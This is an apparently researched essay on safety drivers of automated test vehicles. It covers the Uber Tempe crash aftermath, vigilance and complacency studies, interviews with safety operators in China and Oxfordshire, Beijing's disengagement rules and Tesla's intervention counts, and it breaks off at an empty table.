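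The Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the Maricopa County office had a conflict of interest, considered Uber first and in March 2019 found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. By then Uber had reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

In August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because there was no trial, no jury heard her account of the messages or the argument that Uber had put her in an impossible position. Green maintains that she should never have faced charges, partly because he believes some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. The NTSB's estimate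 of the time available makes that less likely for a driver who was watching the road.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state a week later. Uber closed the Tempe operation in May. It laid off hundreds of safety drivers and replaced them with "mission specialists", who received more rigorous training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018).

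Testing resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop near Uber's offices in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also cut the limit on driving time from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

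Uber also changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians who cross midblock. The software no longer suppressed braking, and it could brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. Uber quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. Uber and Volvo fixed the radar interference, so Volvo's emergency braking stayed on in autonomous mode.

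Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. But Uber ran this simulation itself, and engineers who know which crash they have to prevent can adjust software to prevent it. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it ended the suppression, but at the time it was driving at no more than 25 mph on a single mile of road, a much easier test than Tempe.

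Uber set up an independent safety department and began to introduce a safety management system, a formal method of assessing and controlling risk that is common in aviation. It expected this to take until 2024. After the NTSB's findings, the company also promised to publish more safety information about its cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). In December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, so it never completed the safety program itself.

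### Whether a takeover target played a part

A driver must see a hazard before she can hesitate to respond to it, and Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, so her reaction took roughly a second. In California's first disengagement reports, drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took an average of about 0.83 seconds to react to a warning. Vasquez's final second therefore shows no sign that she hesitated.

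She had also taken over earlier on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signaled that it was ending autonomous mode. Vasquez took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet, and switched autonomous mode back on after ten seconds. One takeover that the car requested is weak evidence about her willingness to intervene, but it shows that she could respond to an audible alert. At that speed of response, an alert when the software first failed to recognize Herzberg, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have come in time, but an alert at the start of the suppression would have come too late.

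Her pay is no better evidence for the theory. Vasquez received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, the quarter in which she started working alone. Uber's stated criteria of professionalism, collaboration and initiative were broad enough that a supervisor could in principle have marked a driver down for taking over too often. But investigators found no sign that supervisors had watched video of Vasquez driving, so the bonus is weak evidence of how well she monitored the car.

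The NTSB's final report and its two detailed factual reports, on Uber's operations and on the automated system, do not mention the 13-mile target or any other goal for the number of takeovers. Investigators could have pursued the subject, because the New York Times had published the target five days after the crash. In its discussion of state rules, the NTSB also noted that California's disengagement reports might lead a company to make its software hand over control less readily, "operating at the edge of the safety envelope", but it did not connect this to Uber. The omission is some evidence that investigators found nothing, but they were looking for the cause of this crash, and once the video showed an operator looking down, they had little reason to ask whether other operators felt free to take over.

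A footnote in the NTSB's final report explains that in an emergency Uber expected the operator to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, and not if the software had merely misjudged an object. An operator who followed this strictly would have had to wait until the danger was certain, but Uber also instructed operators to take over for any unsafe maneuver. The footnote most likely describes how Uber's engineers divided the work between software and human in the second when braking was suppressed. If managers also gave operators this instruction, it would have been a reason to hold back, but the NTSB does not describe them doing so.

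Uber's procedures made each takeover a little extra work for the operator. After a takeover, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, and the operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous or "Autonomy" if the car had just behaved oddly. The operator then had to report the event to a supervisor, either after pulling over or at the end of the route. Operators also met a supervisor for 10 to 15 minutes after every shift. Engineers need this kind of information, but a company that wanted fewer takeovers could have used the same conversations to discourage them. The NTSB does not describe what supervisors said in those meetings.

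A target for miles between interventions could also have influenced the engineers who designed the car's warnings, though no document in the investigation links the lack of an alert to the target. If the car had alerted operators every time the software lost track of an object, they would have taken over more often, lowering the average. But Uber said it suppressed braking because of false alarms, which is a sufficient explanation on its own.

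The switch to one operator adds to the firmer evidence that Uber was pressing for more miles. Uber wanted to run more cars, and the NTSB concluded that the change reduced safety and worsened the lack of oversight. A second person in the car that night might have told Vasquez to put the phone away, or might have seen Herzberg first.

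## Experiments on watching an automated system that rarely fails

Rafaela Vasquez had driven the Tempe loop 73 times without serious trouble before the crash. As a test car improves, its driver goes longer without serious trouble, and the disengagement rate gives a rough idea of how long.

### How long a driver waits

A test car that averages 25 mph and needs a takeover every 13 miles, as Uber hoped in Arizona, needs one about every 31 minutes. At the same speed, a car that needs one every 5,596 miles, the rate Waymo reported for 2017, would go about 224 hours between takeovers, or 28 eight-hour shifts.

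| Test cars | Miles between events | Time between events at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Munich van, all disengagements | 4.9 | 12 minutes |
| Uber's target, Arizona, 2018 | 13 | 31 minutes |
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2019, all disengagements | at most 226 | at most 9 hours |
| Waymo, California, 2017 reports | 5,596 | 224 hours (28 shifts) |
| Baidu, California, 2019 reports | 18,050 | 722 hours (90 shifts) |

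At Waymo's 2017 rate, about 96% of eight-hour shifts would have no reportable disengagement if such events occurred independently. Drivers took over more often than the reported count shows, because it left out harmless takeovers, but ending autonomous mode to park the car gives a driver no practice at spotting danger.

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare and unpredictable events "vigilance", and its decline over time the "vigilance decrement". When failures are far apart, the driver has little reason to expect one. Almost every glance away from the road also has no bad consequences, so the driver comes to believe that looking away is safe.

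### The flight simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching an automated system's failures. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

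The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants the share stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant share were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel management tasks, leaving only monitoring, participants caught the routine's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

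Both results are relevant to test driving. A car that behaves much the same way lap after lap resembles the constant routine, however well it drives. A driver with other work to do, such as Uber's operators with their tablets, is in the condition where monitoring suffered. The comparison is limited because the participants met failures within half an hour, while a driver in a mature test program may wait weeks for one.

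In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey review complacency together with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid and so overlook what it fails to flag or follow it when it is wrong. They argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They find complacency in experts as well as beginners, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. They also find that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

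### Ordinary drivers in automated cars

Driving experiments have mostly found the same decline, even without competing tasks. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated vehicle and only had to watch the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

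This seems to conflict with the flight simulator result, since monitoring was the only task here too. The reason may be that a malfunction on an instrument panel is easier to recognize than a hazard in traffic, where the watcher has to judge what other people are about to do. If so, freeing a safety driver from other duties will help less than the 1993 experiments suggest.

Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on real roads in a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue (*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*). All four had Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the human supervises. They timed drivers' responses to a detection task over eight consecutive periods, with the automation on and off. Performance fell further over time with the automation on than with it off.

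The main evidence on the other side is *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), in which 71 people drove four partially automated vehicles. Based on heart rate, heart rate variability and responses to a detection task, it found no difference in alertness or mental workload between manual and partially automated driving. The two studies can both be right, because Biondi and colleagues looked at how performance changed during a drive, and automation could make performance decline faster without much changing the average. Heart rate also shows only whether a driver is awake and engaged, and such a driver could still fail to spot a pedestrian the car has missed.

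Boredom is therefore not a full explanation. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle* links Level 2 driving with a higher workload, which fits the stress people reported in the 40-minute simulation. Supervising a car may tire drivers because it takes effort, even though their hands have almost nothing to do.

Attention can also slip over weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* covers 29 people who drove a car with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups had become worse since the first two weeks, while the third had often been distracted from the start when the system was on.

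Familiarity with a system can help, however. InsideEVs reported on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, in which a teddy bear passed the drivers several times. Almost all of those who had used Level 2 systems before noticed the bear and could say how many times it had passed. Newcomers did worse with the system on than without it. The institute concluded that automation can improve awareness once a driver knows the technology, but does not guarantee it. But noticing something as conspicuous as a teddy bear shows that drivers were looking around, not that they would notice the car was about to make a mistake.

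### Professional operators in Linköping

Few studies cover people who supervise automated vehicles for a living. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) studied all eight safety operators of a shuttle service in Linköping, Sweden, in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*. The shuttles drive a 3.7 km route through a university campus and a suburb at about 13 km/h. The operators were experienced bus drivers with four days of extra training.

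In the first part of the study, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses in the first and last hours of an afternoon shift and rated their sleepiness every five minutes on a nine-point scale. Their ratings rose by a little over one point an hour, and their heart rates fell by almost five beats a minute over an hour. But their sleepiness was low at the start, and their ratings were not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first. In the second part, which lasted two months, the average rating was about 3, meaning "alert", both before and after work. Only about 1% of ratings reached 7, the lowest rating that means sleepy, although the operators had slept less than six hours on 27% of the recorded nights.

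The operators stayed alert but often failed to check their surroundings. Ahlström and colleagues chose six places on the route and decided in advance where an operator needed to look at each one. The operators almost always looked ahead, but they failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they should have, right in 38% and behind the vehicle in 58%. The shuttles had been running for over a year by then, and the operators divided their glances in almost the same way in both hours, which suggests habit more than tiredness.

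The glasses recorded where the operators' eyes pointed, but not what they noticed in their peripheral vision or whether they took in what they looked at. The study also did not observe the same operators driving a bus by hand, so some of the missing glances may be ordinary habits of experienced drivers. Even so, Ahlström and colleagues consider the results a best case, because the operators had been chosen for their health and dedication, and their employer scheduled shifts sensibly and let them take short breaks when they needed to.

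Outside the recorded sessions, people at the site had told the researchers about shuttles running red lights and hitting obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors. In some of these cases, the operator did not step in. Ahlström and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including looking the wrong way, not expecting trouble, overreliance on the shuttle and failing to see something in plain view. They do not mention pressure to avoid takeovers.

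### What a better rate can mean

The earlier formula used $p$ for the fraction of doubtful situations in which the driver takes over. The experiments show that this fraction has two parts. If a driver notices a fraction $n$ of the doubtful situations and acts on a fraction $a$ of those noticed, then $p = n \times a$ and

$$\text{miles per disengagement} = \frac{1}{s \times n \times a}$$

As before, $s$ is the number of doubtful situations per mile. Pressure from a manager lowers $a$, and complacency lowers $n$. The invented figures below, each for 10,000 miles, show four ways to double the rate.

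| Change | Doubtful situations | Driver notices | Driver takes over | Miles per takeover | Situations without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 80 | 125 | 20 |
| Better software | 50 | 40 | 40 | 250 | 10 |
| More reluctant driver | 100 | 80 | 40 | 250 | 60 |
| Less attentive driver | 100 | 40 | 40 | 250 | 60 |
| Slightly better software, less attentive driver | 80 | 40 | 40 | 250 | 40 |

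The last row shows the case to worry about in an honest company. The software has improved by a fifth, the driver has relaxed because failures are rarer, and the rate has doubled. Nobody has hidden anything or told the driver to wait, yet the car now has to handle problems without the driver twice as often as at the start. Engineers who rely on the rate would think the software had improved far more than it had, and might remove the safety driver too early.

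Laboratory researchers can separate these cases because they know how many failures they staged and can calculate the share that people missed. A road test produces only the number of takeovers. To find the share that drivers missed, a company would have to search its recordings for doubtful situations in which the driver did nothing, and check where the driver was looking in each.

### Countermeasures

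After the Tempe crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program linked to SAE International, published voluntary guidance for safety drivers, *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). SAE International incorporated that content into its own voluntary guidance, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). The SAE guidance covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2 systems, although Level 2 drivers also have to supervise the car in real time.

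A second person in the car is the most obvious safeguard. SAE recommended one in its 2019 revision, partly so the two could keep each other attentive, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. The flight simulator results support this in one respect, since a colleague who takes notes lets the driver concentrate on monitoring. However, none of these experiments compared one person with two in a test car, and Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about teams suggests that two people can also trust a machine too much.

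The consortium recommends two people during early-stage testing, but warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. A company that follows this advice may therefore remove the second person just as the driver's task becomes harder. To address this, the consortium recommends relying more on driver monitoring as the technology matures.

It asks companies to monitor drivers with live warnings about things like where they are looking, or to review recordings periodically. A camera could have caught Vasquez's long downward glances. It would probably have been less useful in Linköping, where operators mainly fell short in checking to the sides and rear, unless the system had data on where an operator should look at each point on the route. Francesca Favaro, who leads safety research at Waymo, said that cameras can help but that technology alone isn't the solution, according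 to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022).

The experiments support shorter stints than the guidance does. The consortium suggests a baseline of a 15-minute break after every two hours of autonomous driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and the driver's rest. It admits that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers and points to the rules for pilots, truckers and train crews. In the simulators, performance fell within 20 to 40 minutes, so Koopman's suggestion of shifts as short as 30 minutes is closer to the evidence. The Linköping operators had breaks and were about as alert at the end of the day as at the start. This is consistent with breaks helping, but nobody there tried a different schedule for comparison.

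Drivers can also take the wheel back at intervals when nothing is wrong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency, and its computer model reproduces the effect. A test fleet that does this logs fewer autonomous miles but needs no extra equipment. The practice would not necessarily have raised a company's disengagement rate in California, since a planned return to manual driving was neither a failure nor a safety takeover. A company that pushes its drivers for mileage, as Uber's leaders did, would still have a reason to avoid it.

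Staged failures let a company test whether drivers respond. The consortium recommends staging them on closed courses, in both initial and refresher training, and never on public roads. It also allows simulators for high-risk practice. Keeping staged failures off public roads protects the public, but a driver on a closed course knows that something is about to go wrong. The company therefore learns how well the driver takes over, but little about the driver's attention in the sixth hour of an ordinary shift.

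Better displays could help a driver who is already looking. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulator and had the automation fail without warning, for example by not detecting a pedestrian. Some drivers saw colored boxes on the windshield view around every object the car had detected, some saw the car's planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. A pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the analysis suggests that better awareness led to better takeovers. Showing the planned path increased trust most.

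Safety drivers may not need more trust in the system. The study also split its drivers among eight combinations of display and lighting, or about six in each if the groups were equal, and the participants were young drivers rather than professionals. A display can also draw a driver's eyes away from the road. The Linköping operators spent about 5% of their time looking at a screen that showed what the shuttle had detected, and Ahlström and colleagues point out that this leaves less time to find hazards the shuttle has missed. Boxes drawn over the driver's view of the road should reduce that problem.

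SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July, also sets out an examination that individual drivers can take to certify their skills, and test organizations can use the result when hiring. This should help exclude people who handle a car badly in an emergency, but it probably won't do much about complacency, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts suffer from it too.

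Because each measure has gaps, Waymo proposes combining them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) covers preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue among its test drivers. Ahlström and colleagues say such programs consist of education, guidelines for reporting fatigue, live vigilance checks, extra activities to keep drivers engaged, and schedules that adapt to the driver. They add that the full range works only if drivers and employers trust each other, because a driver who fears the consequences won't report being tired.

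Nearly all of these measures are for drivers who have stopped watching. The consortium's guidance tells companies to encourage drivers to share safety concerns openly and to document unplanned takeovers after each trip. But it gives no advice on takeover targets or on judging drivers by how often they intervene, so a company could follow all of it and still reward the driver with the fewest takeovers.

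## Interviews with safety drivers in China

Written instructions at Google and Uber told drivers to take over freely, but supervisors may ask for something different in practice, and drivers are best placed to report it. The most detailed testimony comes from China, where Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023).

### The 26 drivers

The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found drivers through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, and then through drivers they had already met. They sought out women and people from different companies, and stopped recruiting when new interviews added little. Each driver received $30. The 26 drivers had worked for eight Chinese companies and had between six months and five and a half years of experience. Only two were women, and nine of the 26 had left the job.

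Two of the researchers first watched safety drivers at work. Between March and July 2022, pairs of researchers then interviewed the drivers one at a time by online voice call, for about an hour each. They asked about the driver's background, daily work, view of the technology, interactions with the car, and well-being. Two or three researchers labeled the passages in each transcript by subject, and the team grouped the labels into themes.

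This method is good for identifying the kinds of pressure drivers face, but it can't show how common they are. Drivers who recommend one another may share an employer, and those with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The study leaves out company names to protect the drivers, so readers can't compare a driver's account with the employer's published figures.

### Being told to wait

Many of the drivers told Chu and colleagues that their companies gave them guidance on when to take over, but the guidance differed. One driver's company wanted its drivers "to be less sensitive to takeovers" because, the driver explained, nobody learns what the car would have done if they step in at the first sign of trouble. Another driver's manager told drivers to take over promptly if anything felt wrong, because testing the car's limits put the company's property and their own safety at risk.

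The first company's stated reason for making drivers wait was the quality of its data, not its place in a ranking, though waiting also lowers the takeover count. A company that never publishes a disengagement rate can have the same reason. The practice isn't confined to China. According to The Drive, Tesla trained one group of test drivers to push its software to the limit.

Engineers need to know what the car would have done without a takeover, but they can sometimes find out without making a driver wait on a public road. Waymo replays takeovers in simulation, and researchers in Shanghai have tried something similar. In *基于反事实推断的自动驾驶路测险态场景推演*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted takeovers from road tests into those caused by a lack of trust, those that avoided a hazard and those that improved the drive. They then rebuilt the scenes in a simulator to see how the car would have carried on.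 These simulations can be wrong, but their errors don't put anyone on the road in immediate danger.

Company guidance mattered most when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers said they took control by instinct in an emergency, and one said there was no time to think about the company's requirements. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. A company's instruction to wait would therefore lower $a$ in the earlier formula (the share of noticed situations in which the driver acts), mainly by preventing takeovers in mild situations.

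That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a mild situation can become an emergency while the driver waits. One driver said that some situations develop too fast for anyone to change the outcome. Drivers may also be more likely to remember the emergencies in which they reacted well.

Drivers also had their own reasons to delay taking over. One admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity, despite knowing that this broke the rules and that the system might record it. Others learned the car's limits mainly by trial and error, because engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed in each software update. In most of the systems the drivers had worked with, taking control switched off the automation, so they could not make even a light correction and still see what the car would do.

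### Pay, standing and blame

The car's system recorded each takeover so that the development team could look for defects. The drivers' accounts in the study don't include a supervisor marking anyone down for taking over too often, and the study gives no direct evidence that takeovers affected pay. Companies commonly judged drivers on miles driven, hours worked and, above all, accident rate. Eight drivers said an accident could bring punishment or dismissal. This emphasis on accidents gave drivers a reason to take over early, and the mileage measure did little to discourage it.

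The effect of takeovers on a driver's standing is harder to judge. One driver avoided asking a manager about simple problems for fear of seeming incompetent, and another did not share guesses about the car's faults until certain of them. Both were talking about technical knowledge rather than takeovers, but a driver with those worries might find it hard to defend a takeover that an engineer considered needless.

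The drivers complained most about blame. Chinese traffic law did not treat a self-driving car as a responsible party, so the safety driver was held responsible for its violations. One driver said the company would compensate drivers for a ticket but couldn't restore the points lost from their licenses. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. At one company, an experienced driver who had trained a newcomer was also responsible for the newcomer's accidents.

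The Beijing Municipal Government's trial rules for road testing, *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*, are consistent with this testimony. They treat the test driver as the driver of the car in any accident or traffic violation. Before testing begins, the driver must sign a promise to accept whatever responsibility the traffic police assign, though the company must promise to cover the compensation.

Some companies took full responsibility for a collision if the system had been driving without any human interference, which gave a driver who saw a crash coming a reason not to touch the controls. One driver described being at fault either way, for being involved in the accident after taking over or for neglecting the job by not doing so. Several said they would still take over, even if it couldn't prevent the crash, but one of them did not know what colleagues would do. Their answers are believable, but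 few people would admit to a researcher that they would let a car crash to protect themselves.

Chinese lawyers still disagree about the liability of safety drivers who fail to take over. *人机共驾接管失败时安全员的过失责任* (Yang, 2025) examines whether a driver who fails to take over before a fatal crash can avoid liability for negligence because they reasonably relied on the machine. Those who accept this defense would allow it only in exceptional cases, with courts weighing the level of automation, the driver and how the two interact. A broad defense would be fairer to drivers whose company had told them to wait, but it would also weaken one of their reasons to take over.

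### Drivers who said their attention didn't fade

Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few said that their attention fell over time, and some said it rose, which contradicts most of the vigilance experiments. Chu and colleagues suggest that the drivers stayed alert because their stints were short, typically no more than an hour, the city streets were unpredictable, and they were in danger themselves. They also accept that drivers may not have wanted to admit neglecting their duty.

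The two kinds of evidence may also measure different things. The shuttle operators in Linköping rated themselves alert but often failed to check behind the vehicle. Some of the Chinese companies' cars drove so cautiously that other vehicles were liable to rear-end them. One driver said that safety drivers therefore had to watch closely behind the car and that novices didn't always manage it.

Feeling focused was also tiring, and one driver described being very tired at the end of the day. Axios reported in 2022 that monitoring a self-driving car can be tiring because there is often nothing to do, but these drivers found it tiring because something might happen at any moment. By contrast, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *辅助驾驶系统对重型卡车驾驶员长途驾驶中疲劳程度的影响*, recorded more than 120 hours of long-distance driving by Chinese truck drivers and found less fatigue with driver assistance than without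 it. Reaction times rose by 0.032 seconds for every two hours of manual driving but did not change significantly with assistance. However, the truckers were not testing a prototype in city traffic, and three of the study's six authors worked for Zhijia, a company that develops automated trucks.

### Accounts from Wuhan and Oxfordshire

Much other interview research covers private owners, such as the 17 Tesla users in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), who have no employer telling them when to take over. Accounts by professionals are rarer, and employers often collect them or help others do so. The outsourcing company TaskUs used its own research division to study the people who step in when self-driving cars need manual control.

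Sixth Tone's *On the Go*, a favorable article translated from *Beijing Youth Daily*, profiles two safety operators for Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan. Wang Juan said that operators had to take control "right away" in certain conditions and record what had happened, and that every takeover went to Baidu's programmers as data. Li Cheng earned roughly what he had made driving for a ride-hailing app, 200 to 300 yuan a day after fuel, but with insurance and steadier work. Neither mentioned any pressure to delay taking over. Both still worked for Baidu and had done well there, so their accounts are better evidence of its official procedure than of what happens when a driver disagrees with it.

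A British trial shows in more detail how takeovers decline. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed all six safety operators of an automated minibus in Oxfordshire, twice each, along with their trainer. The trainer told the operators to take back control if in doubt, but also said that "obviously we like it to be in autonomous as much as possible". Because the operators were tense on their first few loops, the trainer encouraged them to relax and override the bus less often.

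The operators overrode the bus less often over time. At first some took control "for every small reason", but by the second service, on a longer route a few months later, one reported doing so once or twice a circuit. The software had improved, the operators had learned how the bus drove, and the trainer had asked for fewer overrides, so the drop can't be credited to any one of these. Operators took over more often again when the bus was carrying passengers or traffic was heavy, because they wanted to spare people sudden braking and avoid holding up other drivers.

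One operator recalled not taking control immediately when the bus went up on the curb at a roundabout, because it usually corrected itself. Yet Flower and colleagues write that both services ran without any safety incidents or near misses. However they defined those terms, the operator described a delayed takeover that does not appear in the safety record.

These operators had reason to be positive about the trial. The bus company, which led the project, had picked them partly for their attitude towards it, and the interviewer noticed how much they wanted to take part in the next stage. The researchers' university was also a partner. Even so, the operators talked freely about being frightened and about the bus's faults, and the trainer, rather than a disgruntled driver, disclosed that operators were encouraged to override less.

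### What Beijing does with takeovers

Beijing collects far more about each takeover than California did. Its trial rules define a disengagement as any exit from autonomous mode, so a company can't leave some out on the grounds that safe operation didn't require them. Every three months, the company must submit the car's recorded data from 90 seconds before each disengagement to 30 seconds after it. Cars must also send video and sound from the cabin to a supervision platform in real time. An inspector could use these recordings to tell whether a driver who was slow to take over was watching the road or looking at a phone. But the quarterly data cover only takeovers that happened, and the rules don't require anyone to search the remaining video for moments when the driver should have taken over but didn't.

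Under the same rules, companies get permission for wider testing mainly through mileage and a clean accident record. They need 5,000 km of road testing to register more than five cars in one batch, and 30,000 km before testing with the driver's seat empty. Test drivers must have 50 hours of training, including at least 10 hours of taking over in dangerous situations, and must rest for half an hour in every two hours.

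The public has seen much less. Beijing's 2018 annual report, *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试2018年度工作报告*, lists each company's cars and kilometers but no takeovers. The South China Morning Post complained in *China's first report on self-driving cars* that this didn't help readers compare the companies. For 2019, TechNode (2020) reported that the city had published the number of disengagements, while Caixin Global (2020) reported that it had not said how often drivers took control to avoid an accident. These reports can both be true if the city published only the total number of disengagements.

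According to Caixin Global, the city attributed 86% of the 2019 disengagements to people changing data recorders or test routes or to personal reasons, and the other 14% to software failures. Takeovers by drivers because the car seemed about to make a mistake don't clearly fit either group. If the city counted them under personal reasons, it attributed them to the driver rather than the car.

The press ranked companies by the size of their testing. China Daily's *Baidu tops list of autonomous vehicle road tests in Beijing* (2021) put Baidu first for its 55 cars and its mileage. Safety drivers can hardly improve a company's place in that kind of ranking by hesitating to take over.

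The disengagement rate matters more at the last stage of testing. From October 2021, Beijing's pilot zone let companies move the safety operator first to the passenger seat, then to the back row, and finally out of the car. To reach the final stage, cars had to meet strict requirements that included mileage and disengagement rate, according to The Robot Report, and ten of Pony.ai's cars passed. A poor rate could therefore delay a company's permit to remove its drivers, so a company close to the limit would benefit if its drivers waited longer before taking over. Chu and colleagues interviewed drivers while companies were working through these stages, but no driver in the study links an instruction to wait with a permit.

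Beijing's rules also apply only in Beijing. Zhao, Cui and Liu (2026) report that Chinese regulators lack capacity and that enforcement varies by region, so a safety driver elsewhere may bear the same legal blame without anyone checking the cabin video.

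## Tesla's intervention counts and its test drivers

Paid test drivers at Tesla have said that supervisors objected to takeovers, which no Uber driver is on record as saying. Tesla announces its progress in miles between interventions, although California's disengagement reports never covered the software these drivers were testing.

### A measure without published figures

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives on city streets and highways while the owner supervises. Tesla classes it as Level 2, and the disengagement reports left out systems below Level 3. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for approval in Europe, explains that an SAE level reflects how the maker intends to divide responsibility between driver and system, not what the technology can do. FSD could therefore drive for weeks without help and still be Level 2, as long as Tesla required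 someone to supervise it. That person has much the same job as the safety driver in a Waymo test car.

Tesla has used takeovers to measure its progress. In 2017 it planned to send a car from California to New York without human intervention, according to Teslarati. In its 2024 roadmap, Tesla claimed a roughly threefold improvement in miles between "necessary interventions", though Electrek pointed out that the company had never released a figure to compare this with. In October 2024, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of AI, told investors that version 12.5 had increased miles between critical interventions a hundredfold since January, and that he expected the increase to reach a thousandfold with version 13, according to AllMind's transcript, *TSLA Q3 2024 Earnings Call*.

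Outsiders can't check either multiple without a starting figure. Tesla has the data, since its monthly reports mention miles between disengagements, as Electrek noted.

### What makes an intervention critical

On the same call, Elluswamy came close to defining a critical intervention when he predicted that by the second quarter of 2025 FSD would overtake the average human in "miles per critical intervention, call it collision in that case". On that reading, a critical intervention is a takeover that prevented a crash. Identifying one requires judging what would have happened without the takeover, which Waymo does with a simulator.

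Tesla owners are the first to classify their own takeovers. After a takeover, the screen shows the question "Why did you intervene?" with the answers Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026). Since late April 2026 the question has stayed on the screen until the owner picks an answer or records a voice message, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. Some owners told Electrek that they tap an answer at random to clear it. Electrek also objected that the question appears just when the driver should be concentrating on the road. Answering it adds a small chore to every takeover, as Uber's tablet did, and so gives owners a slight reason to tolerate a minor fault.

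Tesla's professional testing in Europe shows how much failure counts depend on the definition of a failure. Between June and November 2025, trained drivers tested FSD on fixed routes in six cities. Tesla scored 233,021 encounters with features such as crosswalks, traffic lights and roundabouts. An encounter was a failure if the safety driver had to disengage FSD to keep the car safe or within the law. Tesla counted only disengagements during these predefined encounters.

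The pass rate was 99%. The 2,267 failures came in about 14,200 miles of driving, estimated from the published route lengths and numbers of runs. That is one failure every 6.3 miles, although a single disengagement could fail several encounters at once, and Tesla had picked the routes for their difficulty. Tesla also gives a separate pass rate for safety-critical events, which is 100% in every category, so it judged that none of the failures was safety-critical, including 846 at traffic lights.

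Under this scoring, a driver can affect the result by waiting. If the car handles a junction awkwardly and the driver lets it finish, the encounter may pass. Tesla's written criteria also require the car to behave safely and legally, so a bad maneuver that the driver allowed would still fail if someone reviewed the encounters without takeovers.

### The owners' tracker

Tesla owners have filled part of the gap through the FSD Community Tracker, which collects reports from volunteers who log problems on the car's screen as they drive. The tracker counts a disengagement as critical if the driver took over to avoid an accident or to stop the car from running a red light, driving on the wrong side of the road or doing anything else unsafe. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane, or out of courtesy, is non-critical. The tracker usually classes a tap on the accelerator as an "intervention"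 rather than a disengagement.

Different ways of counting give very different figures for FSD.

| Software | What counts | Miles per event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
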